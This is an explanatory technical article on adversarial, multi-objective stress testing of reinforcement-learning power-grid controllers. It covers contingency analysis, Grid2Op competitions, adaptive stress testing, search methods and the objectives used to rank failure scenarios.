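# Adversarial multi-objective stress testing of learned power-grid controllers

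## Power grids, rare events and controllers that learn

Adversarial multi-objective stress testing is a method for finding the conditions under which an automatic controller fails. On electricity grids, it is used to test learned controllers, which are control policies produced by training, usually reinforcement learning. Older controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. A search algorithm, called the adversary, runs the learned controller in a simulated grid and chooses disturbances, such as line outages, forecast errors and sensor faults. A disturbance is anything outside the controller's command that changes the grid or its measurements, and a scenario is a starting state of the grid together with a timed sequence of disturbances. The method is multi-objective because the adversary ranks scenarios on several criteria together, such as how likely they are, how much harm they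 do and how much they differ from one another. The search is useful even if no attacker is involved, because storms and worn-out transformers also cause disturbances.

### How one outage becomes many

A transmission grid carries power at 100,000 volts or more from generators to substations, where transformers lower the voltage for local distribution. Its operators have to balance generation and load, hold voltage within a safe range and keep every line within its thermal limit, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025).

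An imbalance changes the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. A grid stores very little energy, so when a large generator drops out, the remaining machines give up some of their rotational energy to cover the gap. They slow down, and the frequency falls with them. If it falls far enough, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which engineers call load shedding. Voltage is more local because it depends heavily on reactive power, the part of an alternating flow that swings back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing work. Reactive power travels poorly over long distances. The thermal limit is the simplest constraint. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags towards the ground, so protective equipment disconnects it before the damage becomes permanent.

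Disconnecting a line moves the problem elsewhere. Nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen town; when a line opens, its flow shifts to the remaining lines as physics dictates. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, use the standard linear approximation, in which the flow on line $\ell$ after the loss of line $e$ is

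$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\, f_e .$$

Here $f_\ell$ and $f_e$ are the flows before the loss, and $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the lost line's flow that shifts to $\ell$. For example, suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 70 megawatts each. If one fails, half of its flow shifts to each of the others, which now carry 105. If nobody reduces the flow in time, protection disconnects one of those too, and the last line has to carry all 210. Such a chain of overloads and disconnections is called a cascade. In a meshed grid, the displaced flow can also overload lines that are not next to the original fault. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, link a large part of the risk in operating modern grids to local overloads that trip lines and shift flows beyond the immediate area,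 after which a cascade may follow.

### N-1, and why nobody checks every N-k

Engineers call the loss of a piece of grid equipment a contingency. The N-1 rule requires a grid to survive any single contingency. According to *Optimization of computational budget for power system risk assessment* (2018), flows must stay below the thermal limits after any unplanned single loss, or a corrective action must bring them back within a short authorised time. The three parallel lines would pass at 200 megawatts, but at 210 they break the rule unless an operator can correct the overload in time, even though no line exceeds its limit while all three are in service. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation obliges operators to meet the N-1 criterion, according to *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment* (2013). Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) still describe it as the primary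 operational standard in *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*.

N-1 leaves out the loss of several elements together, which engineers write as N-k. The number of ways to lose $k$ elements out of $n$ is $\binom{n}{k}$, and it grows very fast. The French grid has about 10,000 lines. If one power-flow calculation took a hundredth of a second (an assumption, for scale), the work would come to this:

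| Lines lost together | Combinations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 5.8 days |
| 3 | about 167 billion | 53 years |

A thousand processors could check the pairs of outages in about eight minutes, but the triples would still take 19 days. The results would be useless by then, because the check has to start again whenever the grid's state changes. Mai and colleagues point out that the same outage can be harmless under light load and critical under stress.

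On a model of the Polish grid with about 3,000 buses (a bus is a node where lines, generators and loads meet), the 2013 screening algorithm certified 99.9% of double outages as safe, leaving 0.1% for direct analysis. For larger $k$, Mai and colleagues rely on a small subset of combinations causing most of the damage. They trained a generative model to propose members of that subset, and on benchmark networks of up to 118 buses it found more severe outages than uniform random sampling for the same number of power-flow calculations. Both results come from conventional contingency analysis, with no learned controller acting on the grid.

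Adding a controller makes the space even larger because timing now matters. An outage at noon changes what the controller does at 12:05, which changes the state of the grid when the next outage occurs. On a network of 186 lines, there are about 70 billion ways to choose just two outages and their start times over one week of five-minute steps.

### A controller as a policy

Researchers usually describe grid control as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the current decision. It has four parts:

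- The state $s_t$ is the condition of the grid at time $t$: the flow on each line, the output of each generator, each load, and which pieces of equipment connect to which.
- The action $a_t$ is what the controller does, for example reconnecting one line or moving a generator from one busbar to another inside a substation.
- The transition $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. Part of it is physics, since the flows follow from the connections, and part is chance, since wind and demand shift.
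- The reward $r_t$ is a number for how good the step was, such as 1 for surviving it, or minus the cost of the generation that the controller had to move.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a learned controller is a policy whose parameters training has set so as to raise the expected sum of rewards

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

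where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The choice of reward is the designer's, and it can matter a great deal. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained the same kind of controller on a 14-bus network with different rewards. With a bare survival reward it lasted 7,937 of 8,064 steps on average at its best, and with a composite reward that mixed several goals, 4,484.

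Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) observes that this rules out practice on a physical grid. The controller therefore learns in a simulator. It also usually includes other components besides a neural network. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller uses its neural network only when the load on the most heavily loaded line passes a threshold, and otherwise does not intervene. Other designs reconnect lines by a fixed rule, or simulate the neural network's suggestions before acting on one. A stress test therefore tests the whole controller, and a failure may come from the threshold or the rule rather than the neural network.

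### Three control tasks

Congestion, where lines run close to or over their limits, builds up over minutes. A controller can relieve it by changing the topology, which means rerouting power by switching lines or by splitting a substation's equipment between two separate busbars. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying generators to change their output is expensive. Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many options. The 14-bus network has 405 topology actions, and the 2020 edition of the main competition had more than 70,000.

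Voltage control spans seconds to hours. Inverters on batteries and solar panels can adjust reactive power almost at once, while shifting demand to another part of the day is slow. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the slow kind as one of its tasks. A controller adjusts six flexible loads on a 33-bus distribution network every half-hour for a day. It earns reward for low losses and incurs a separate safety cost for voltage violations.

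Frequency control and emergency load shedding leave only seconds to act, too little time for a human to review the controller's decision first. After the loss of a large generator, the controller has to find replacement power or cut customers off. If it cuts too little, frequency keeps falling, and if it cuts too much, customers lose power unnecessarily.

Results on one of these tasks are weak evidence about the others. Van der Sar and colleagues note that in the competitions described next, the simulator handles voltage control and balances generation and load. A good result there is therefore evidence only about managing congestion.

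### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

RTE, the French transmission operator, launched the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions in 2019. All but the earliest ran on Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator for sequential grid operation, in which one step normally represents five minutes. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the simulator starts each step by reading the next values of consumption and planned production from a prepared time series. It then calculates what each generator and battery will deliver once the controller's requests take effect, and a power-flow solver computes the current in every line. If a line's load is far too high, or has been too high for too long, the simulator disconnects that line and runs the solver again, repeating this until no more lines trip. The controller receives the new state only after this process ends, so a whole cascade can happen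 within a single step, before the controller can act again.

According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* page, an overload may by default last two steps before the line trips, and the controller may change one substation and one line per step. The 2026 competition's rules allowed three steps of overload, but a line loaded above twice its limit tripped immediately. They also allowed one change of each kind per region.

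*HUGO* (2024), a paper on a topology controller, lists three events that end a Grid2Op episode, or run through a scenario, early. These are the disconnection of any load or generator, the grid splitting into islands, and the solver finding no solution. An episode also ends when no feasible set of outputs can meet the generator requests. A blackout at one substation therefore counts as a failure just as a national collapse would, and a solver failure may reflect either a real voltage collapse or a numerical difficulty. Krame Kadurha and colleagues, whose controller uses optimisation and simulation with no learned decision rule, report 58 failures in 764 local runs, of which 51 occurred in the solver and 7 came from infeasible generator requests. Neither label gives the amount of load lost, so an adversary that ranks failures by severity has to compute it separately.

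Scoring has changed between editions. In 2019, any cascading failure brought a score of zero for the scenario, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 scale, which ran from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100 for completing the scenario with a further 20% saving in operating cost. Matching the result of doing nothing scored 0, and completing the scenario scored 80. The ranking used the average over 24 week-long scenarios. In 2026 there were 208 final scenarios, and renewable energy use counted for a fifth of the score. Each competition also used its own time series, so controllers are difficult to compare across editions, as *RL2Grid* (2025) cautions. Episodes in that benchmark last a month.

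### Rare events and unexpected events

A rare event is a scenario with low probability under a stated model of disturbances. An unexpected event is a scenario that the model, or the simulator, does not contain. In the 2026 competition, unannounced outages could strike only 22 of the 186 lines, in three regions, with about 32 hours between outages in a region and an average duration of two hours. Each region would have a line out about one-sixteenth of the time. If the regions were independent and every planned outage went ahead, all three would have a line out at once in roughly one step out of 4,000. This is a rare event that enough simulation will produce. The sudden loss of one of the other 164 lines is an unexpected event because it cannot occur in simulation under those rules, though it might be more common than the triple outage on a real grid.

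The modeller therefore chooses the boundary between rare and unexpected events. *Anticipating contingengies in power grids using fast neural net screening* (2018) assigns probability $\pi$ to each single outage and $\pi^2$ to each double outage, and ignores triple outages, while acknowledging that they carry a residual risk. Under that model, a particular double outage is rare and a triple outage is unexpected, but adding a term for triple outages would make them rare instead.

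When power-system engineers write "case study", they usually mean a numerical run on a benchmark network. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), for example, the case study is a simulation in which an opponent may disconnect lines at every step, to imitate a developing natural disaster. Outside engineering, most readers would take the phrase to mean an investigation of something that happened. "Historical case" is a clearer term for a real grid disturbance, such as the Iberian blackout of 2025, that investigators have reconstructed from records. Historical cases are needed because a benchmark run only shows how a controller copes with what its authors thought to simulate, and can't show whether they left out something that real grids do.

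### What an average score hides

Averages are a poor guide even to the events that the simulator does contain. Zetto and colleagues report an average of 7,937 steps, or 98.43% of the horizon, over about 100 held-out scenarios. That average would result if every scenario ended 127 steps early, or if three ended halfway through and nearly all the rest ran to completion. The difference matters to an operator. Completing more scenarios also does not always mean a higher score. The controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues completed 184 of 208 validation scenarios with a score of 72.93, then 189 of 208 final scenarios with a score of 64.39, and they have not yet isolated the cause.

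For rare failures the problem is worse. Suppose a controller scores 80 in every week-long episode except for one in 10,000, where it causes an immediate blackout and scores −100. Its true average is 79.982, which no leaderboard would distinguish from 80. Random testing will probably not reveal the blackout either. If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ episodes contain no failure is

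$$(1-p)^n .$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this comes to 0.905, so a thousand random episodes miss the failure about 90% of the time. The 208 scenarios of the 2026 final would miss it 98% of the time, and the 24 of 2020 almost always. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000 episodes. With week-long episodes, a single grid would fail this way about once every 192 years. That may be acceptable for one small network, but if twenty national grids ran the same controller, one of them would black out about once a decade.

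## How a search finds disturbances that make a controller fail

Random episodes almost never reach a failure that happens once in 10,000 weeks, so a stress test has to steer the simulator towards failures. Before the search starts, the tester settles four things:

- The controller $\pi$, whose parameters stay frozen throughout.
- The simulator, which takes the grid's state $s_t$, the controller's action and a disturbance $x_t$, and returns the next state.
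- The set $X$ of allowed disturbances, for example which lines may trip and how large a forecast error may be.
- The failure set $E$, which contains every state that counts as a failure, such as any state with a disconnected load.

The search then looks for a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}$ that takes the grid from its starting state $s_0$ into $E$. For the sequence to determine the outcome, the controller must respond to it the same way each time. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) therefore assumes that the tester can remove any randomness from the system under test. A learned policy that picks its actions at random needs a fixed random seed.

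### Any failure, the worst or the most likely

The easiest goal is to find any failure, which engineers call falsification. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), falsification algorithms usually compute how close a simulated run came to failure and search for runs that come closer. They handle much larger systems than formal verification, which checks every state of a mathematical model. Unlike formal verification, though, falsification generally can't prove that a model has no failures, because the search may miss some.

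A search for the worst failure maximises severity, such as the megawatts of load disconnected. A search for the most likely failure solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the disturbance under the tester's model.

Suppose that two sequences black out a small grid. The probabilities and loads here are invented, and the log column gives natural logarithms.

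| Sequence | Probability | Log-probability | Load lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent line outages | 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 | −13.8 | 900 MW |
| One line outage and a forecast error | 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 | −10.8 | 300 MW |

(Steps in which nothing happens also contribute a factor, but it is nearly the same in both rows.) Falsification can return either sequence. The search for the worst failure returns the double outage, and the search for the most likely failure returns the outage with the forecast error, which is 20 times more likely.

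That ranking depends on the two outages being independent. If the same storm threatens both lines, the second might fail with probability 0.1 once the first has failed. The double outage then has a probability of 0.0001, which makes it five times as likely as the other sequence. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent over time given the simulator's state, so in a grid test that state has to include the storm. Otherwise the search will optimise the wrong probabilities, however good the algorithm is.

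### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues call their search for the most likely failure adaptive stress testing. They developed it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and other researchers have since applied it to cars. The method treats the adversary's task as a Markov decision process of its own. The adversary's action is the disturbance, and its environment is everything else, including the controller. After each step the adversary receives the reward

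$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, whereas the probability of a sequence is a product. Adding the logs gives the log of the product, so the sequence with the largest sum is also the most probable. This works only without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), since a discount would penalise a late outage less than an equally probable early one.

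The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large. If $R_E$ is zero in the example above, the outage with the forecast error scores −10.8, while an episode in which nothing unusual happens scores roughly zero before the final penalty. If that penalty were only 5, the adversary would do best by leaving the grid alone. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) makes the penalty the sum of a large constant and a multiple of the distance to failure. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the constant is 10,000, so that even a very unlikely failure scores better than no failure.

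The distance $d$ guides the search. Without it, every episode that ends safely would get the same penalty, whether it was a near miss or uneventful. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues used the distance at closest approach. On a grid, a natural choice is how close the most heavily loaded line came to its limit, so that a scenario reaching 98% of the limit is treated as more promising than one reaching 60%. But this measure would misdirect the search if the controller's weakness were voltage, because voltage can collapse while the lines still have spare capacity. Lipkis and Agogino note that later work managed without such guidance, although it needed a more specialised solver.

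Lee and colleagues' reward does not depend on how severe a failure is, so once the adversary has found a failure, it searches only for more likely ones. This is one reason to search on several objectives at once.

#### Testing a controller without opening it

The adversary needs only three functions from the simulator and doesn't need access to the controller's parameters. One function resets the simulator to its starting state, one advances it by a step, and one reports whether the episode has ended. The step function applies the disturbance, lets the controller respond, and returns the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the distance to failure.

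ACAS X made the search harder because the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied it as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in a given state, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. A grid operator could test a vendor's controller in the same way. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so a solver can't improve a scenario by changing a seed slightly.

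Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three were told to climb, which left them no further apart vertically. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. Where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

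#### What "most likely" leaves out

Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound, since no other failure is more likely. This holds only if the search found the true maximum, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck at a local one. The bound also applies only to individual sequences, so the total probability of failure can be higher. If 1,000 different double outages each have a probability of 0.000001, their combined probability is about 0.001, or 50 times that of the most likely sequence in the example.

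The numbers are also easy to misread because forecast errors and wind speeds vary continuously, which makes the product in the formula a probability density. One of the collisions had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, but that doesn't mean it would happen once in $10^{17}$ flights. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can mistake such values for evidence of exceptionally low risk, when the density at a single point doesn't show how many similar failures surround it.

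### Choosing a solver

Random search draws disturbances from the probability model and checks whether any cause a failure, so it spends most of its time on nearly normal operation. Lee and colleagues gave random search and tree search the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more collisions as the time increased, while random search found none in any amount of time they tried.

Gradient methods calculate which small change to a disturbance would do the most harm, make that change and repeat. The usual version, projected gradient descent, moves the disturbance back into the allowed set after every step. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a survey of threats to grids, describes its use in conventional grid optimisation, without a learned controller. A defender schedules generation at the lowest cost while an attacker looks for the equipment failures that raise the cost most. Covering outages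 of up to three elements took about 21 minutes on an ordinary laptop. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses projected gradient descent to train a learned controller against cyberattacks.

Gradient-based search suits disturbances that vary smoothly, such as an error in a voltage reading. Outages are harder, because a line is either in service or out, a relay trips at a threshold, and many controllers choose from a fixed list of actions. Small changes to the disturbance may have no effect until one changes the whole episode. Gradient-based search also needs a simulator that supplies derivatives.

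Evolutionary search only needs a score for each complete scenario. It keeps a population of scenarios, alters or recombines the best ones, and discards the worst. Because it holds many candidates at once, it can preserve several kinds of failure, which helps when there is more than one objective. However, it doesn't exploit the order of events, a weakness that Lee and colleagues point out in general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing. If the search moves the first outage by an hour, the controller responds differently, and the later outages that caused the blackout may become harmless.

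Monte Carlo tree search does use the order. It builds a tree of disturbance sequences that starts from $s_0$, and each iteration runs one episode. At every point already in the tree, it chooses the disturbance with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average return after disturbance $x$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ counts the visits to that state, and $N(s,x)$ counts how often the search tried $x$ there. The square-root term is large for disturbances the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets its weight. When the episode leaves the known part of the tree, the search adds a new node, finishes the episode with random disturbances and updates the averages along the path. Another rule limits how many different disturbances the search tries at each node, because otherwise it would never return to the promising ones. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the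 search tries about 177 different disturbances at a node it visits 1,000 times.

Long episodes take a lot of computation to search. The aircraft encounters lasted at most 50 steps, and each two-aircraft search ran 2,000 iterations. A week on a grid has 2,016 five-minute steps, so 2,000 iterations would require simulating about four million steps. At a hundredth of a second per step, that is 11 hours for one starting state, not counting the time the controller needs to choose its actions. The search tree would also be 40 times deeper, so 2,000 iterations would explore very little of it.

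A neural network trained by reinforcement learning can reuse what it learns when the starting state changes, whereas a tree search must start again because its tree applies only to the state at its root. Lipkis and Agogino train what they call a failure policy, which maps any state to a damaging but likely disturbance, and draw a new starting state for every training episode. Reuse matters for grids because load and weather change from hour to hour. However, the method needs access to the simulator's state, and training can be slow.

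Researchers have trained adversaries of this kind against learned grid controllers. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained one to disconnect power lines. *ROAM* (2026) trained an attacker against learned cyber-defence agents on benchmark grids. The attacker worsened one performance measure by a factor of 2.6 for one defender on the 14-bus network and 1.9 for another on the 57-bus network, the grids where each was most vulnerable. *ROAM* attributes this to weaknesses specific to each policy, which a fixed list of attacks could easily miss. Neither experiment ranks the solvers, and Lee and colleagues compared tree search only with random search. The choice of solver for a grid therefore still depends mostly on which disturbances the tester allows and what information the simulator provides.

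### Failures that nobody could prevent, and the same failure again

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures the system could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, where the adversary controlled the pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors. In all 25 failures returned for the version with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then came too close to the car.

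An adversary allowed enough outages could disconnect every line into a substation, and the load there would lose its supply whatever the controller did. An engineer can learn about the network from this, but not about the controller.

To find collisions that were the car's fault, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that identify an improper response to danger. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules in more than a chosen fraction of time steps. Most collisions found with the original reward were not the car's fault. With the new reward, every trajectory contained some improper driving, and most contained it in more than a quarter of their steps. Because the new reward was designed to favor improper driving, these figures are less informative than the failures themselves. In one failure, sensor noise kept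 the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Grids have no obvious equivalent of these driving rules, but the tester can rerun a scenario with different control actions. If any permitted sequence of actions keeps the grid running, the failure was avoidable, at least in the simulator. If none of the sequences tried works, the failure may still have been avoidable, because there are usually far too many sequences to try them all.

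The objective causes this repetition. According to Lipkis and Agogino, a long enough search converges on the peak of the failure distribution, so its best results are all slight variations of one scenario. Restarting from other initial states may lead to other peaks, but each run then starts without information from earlier runs.

Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for reaching a failure with one that grows with the average distance between the new trajectory and the failures already found. To calculate this distance, they divided each trajectory into the same number of segments, averaged the positions in each segment, and measured how far apart the averages of corresponding segments were. For the same number of iterations, the results changed as follows.

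| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

The 10 new failures point to possible faults in the driving policy, although the uninformative type still makes up 60% of the results. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes separately and left their combination to future work. A grid test would also need a different measure of distance, since outages have no path across a road to compare. It could compare which lines tripped, the order in which they tripped and which loads lost supply. If it only compares the lines that tripped first, the search will count different routes to the same voltage collapse as new failures.

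### Comparing two controllers

An operator who wants to replace a controller needs to know where the new one fails and the old one does not. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side, identical except for the controller, and gives both the same seeds. The adversary maximises

$$(R_1 - R_2) + \sum_t \left[\log p_1(x_t) + \log p_2(x_t)\right].$$

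$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the final rewards for the new and old controllers. Each equals $R_E$ if that controller fails and $-d$ otherwise. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the disturbances in the two simulators. The adversary's reward is therefore highest when the new controller fails while the old one stays far from failure.

Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search returned 27,000 paths, and 28 of them had a collision under ACAS X only. With the roles reversed, it found 39 paths with a collision under TCAS only. The 28 came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so many are probably near-duplicates. Neither count measures a collision rate. For rates, they cite ordinary simulations of about six million encounters, in which ACAS X had 20% fewer near collisions. The differential search was more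 useful for showing where the new system was worse. ACAS X waits longer before it alerts pilots, which reduces unnecessary alerts, but the delay can be dangerous when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

Differential testing can also show that a failure was avoidable. This is the case if the old grid controller survives the same disturbances that made the new one fail, using only actions the new one was also allowed to take. Sharing a random seed doesn't guarantee that the disturbances are the same, because they can depend on the state of the grid, which differs once the controllers act differently. The tester should replay the recorded outages on the old controller's grid before attributing the failure to the new controller.

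### Searching a cheap simulator first

A detailed grid simulator may be too slow for thousands of episodes. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first searches a faster, less accurate simulator, then carries the failures it finds over to a detailed one. For each failure, the detailed simulator starts 10 steps before the crash, and the adversary trains to cause a failure from there. When it succeeds, the start moves four steps earlier and training repeats, until the adversary can cause the failure from the beginning. The adversary may depart from the original path, so the two failures need not match exactly. If five moves of the start in a row produce no failure, the procedure rejects the candidate as spurious, a product of the faster simulator's inaccuracy.

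In four experiments with a simulated car, this method needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the detailed simulator as a direct search. Starting from the network already trained in the less detailed simulator reduced the number further in the three experiments that allowed it, but in other runs it prevented the search from finding any failure.

The time saved by the two-stage search depends on how much faster the less detailed simulator is. In one experiment, the direct search took 44,800 detailed steps. The two-stage search took 19,760 detailed steps and 25,600 faster ones, slightly more in total. The two-stage search is still worthwhile if a detailed step is very slow. On NVIDIA's DriveSim, an industrial driving simulator, 4,060 steps took 10 hours, or about nine seconds each.

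The obvious fast simulator for a grid is the linear approximation of power flow. It finds overloaded lines quickly, but it assumes that voltages stay near normal and ignores reactive power, so it cannot represent voltage collapse. A search that begins with this approximation would concentrate on overloads and could miss every failure caused by voltage. Koren and colleagues acknowledge more generally that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the fast one, and that starting from the fast one can make them harder to find. They accept this because they want to find one likely and instructive failure. A tester who wants a representative set of failures should also run some searches directly in the detailed simulator.

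### Training attacker and defender together

All of these methods keep the controller fixed while the adversary learns, whereas Adversarial Resilience Learning trains both. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) defines the method as two groups of agents with conflicting goals that share one simulated system. The attackers and defenders may read the same sensors, but they operate different controls. They affect each other only through the grid, and neither group is told that the other exists.

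Their first demonstration used a small medium-voltage grid with four generators, six transformers and six loads. The attacker controlled the tap changers, which adjust the transformers' voltage ratios, and the defender controlled the generators and loads. The attacker's reward rose when the average voltage moved more than 5% from its normal value, and the defender's reward was the reverse. Late in the run, the attacker had pushed voltages more than 5% above normal, and the defender could not bring the average back.

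This is thin evidence about grids, because it comes from a single run on a static model and Fischer and colleagues could not establish why the defender lost. One possible cause is the order of play. The simulator calculated each agent's reward immediately after that agent's move, so both could collect positive rewards in the same round while the voltage stayed too high. The 5% threshold is also stricter than the European standard they cite, which allows distribution voltages up to 10% from normal, so an average just above 1.05 counts as a win for the attacker but does not necessarily violate the standard.

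Later work expanded what attackers could control. In *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, Veith et al. (2020) propose a team of attackers across the grid, its communication network and the electricity market, against a single defender representing the grid operator. In their example, three attackers control grid equipment, one enters the communication network and one bids in the market. None of them initially knows how the system works, which might let them find combinations of actions that a specialist in one of the three areas would not think to test.

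The joint training is meant to produce a better defender. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2019), a conference version of the idea, describes the attacker as the defender's trainer, so it does not treat the method as a zero-sum game. *Real-Time Resilient Power System Operation*, from outside this research programme, uses a similar design in which the attacker searches for the worst N-k outage while the defender learns to redispatch generation. The paper reports large reductions in load shedding and unserved energy on benchmark grids of 30 and 118 buses.

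However, the defender changes as it trains, so an attack that worked early may fail against the finished controller. The defender may also have become vulnerable again to an old attack that the attacker has stopped trying. The tester therefore has to freeze the defender after training and search again, preferably with a new attacker. Fischer and colleagues' attacker is also rewarded only for harm, regardless of probability, so it searches for damaging failures but does not show which are likely.

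*Putting smart agents through their paces*, an article in the University of Oldenburg's research magazine EINBLICKE (2025/26 issue, last changed May 2026), describes the current state of the programme, now led by the computer scientist Eric Veith. The main addition since the early papers is an algorithm that converts the defender's strategy into a decision tree, so that engineers can see which sensor thresholds lead to which action. The trees also help prevent forgetting. When the neural network's choice conflicts with a rule recorded earlier, the system retrains the network on the old cases.

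Unlike in the 2020 design, the team has also started to give the attacker examples from experts. These are meant to shorten training, which takes several million simulation steps from scratch. One example came from a street in Vienna where many residents own electric cars and plug them in at about the same time after work. The attacker soon learned to use this pattern against the grid, and the defender had to develop a response. The article reports no failure rates, benchmark scores or comparisons with other training methods, so it does not show how much the attacker improves the defender. Veith considers field tests on a real grid "hardly feasible" for now.

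## Searching for likely, severe and varied failures at once

Fischer and colleagues' attacker searched for harmful scenarios without considering their probability. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures, regardless of how much harm they cause. A multi-objective search scores every scenario on several criteria and keeps the scores separate. It returns a set of scenarios rather than one, and the engineer then decides, for example, how many extra megawatts of lost load make up for a tenfold drop in probability.

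### Six objectives and how to measure them

Likelihood is the log-probability of the disturbances under the tester's model, which adaptive stress testing maximises. Some software testers use the word differently. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) defines failure likelihood as the estimated chance that a controller fails once it is in a given scenario. A grid scenario with half the lines out of service would score close to 1 on this measure even though it will practically never happen, so "predicted failure" would be a clearer name.

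Severity is normally the load disconnected, in megawatts. Most scenarios disconnect nobody, though, so the search also needs a measure that rises before a failure. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*, use one in a planning tool from the grid operator Elia:

$$\lambda_o = \sum_e \max\left(0,\; f_e^{\max} - \bar f_e\right).$$

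Here $f_e^{\max}$ is the highest flow on line $e$ after any outage on a prepared list, and $\bar f_e$ is the line's limit. Elia's tool minimises this total to relieve congestion, but an adversary could maximise it instead. Like any measure of line loading, the total misses voltage problems.

To measure avoidability, the tester has to know what the best possible response would have achieved. Research on network interdiction already includes that calculation. In the standard model, which *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (2026) sets out, an attacker picks the $k$ lines whose loss forces the most load shedding, and a defender then runs the damaged grid so as to shed as little as possible. Let $L_\pi(x)$ be the load lost in scenario $x$ under the learned controller, and $L^*(x)$ the smallest loss that any permitted response could achieve. The avoidable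 loss is

$$L_\pi(x) - L^*(x).$$

If the controller loses 400 megawatts and nothing could have saved 350 of them, the avoidable loss is 50 megawatts. Interdiction maximises the unavoidable loss, $L^*$, so its worst cases reveal weaknesses of the network. A test of the controller should maximise the avoidable loss instead. That figure can overstate what a better controller would have saved, because the optimiser used to compute $L^*$ receives the whole scenario in advance, while the controller has no information about the second outage until it happens.

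A scenario's diversity is its distance from the scenarios that the search has already kept. Bartlett and colleagues tried the average distance to all of them and the distance to the nearest cluster after compressing the scenario's features into fewer dimensions. Both measures compare the inputs to the simulation, so they take little compute, but very different inputs can lead to the same failure. Bartlett and colleagues therefore count unique failures separately, by running the scenarios and clustering the resulting trajectories.

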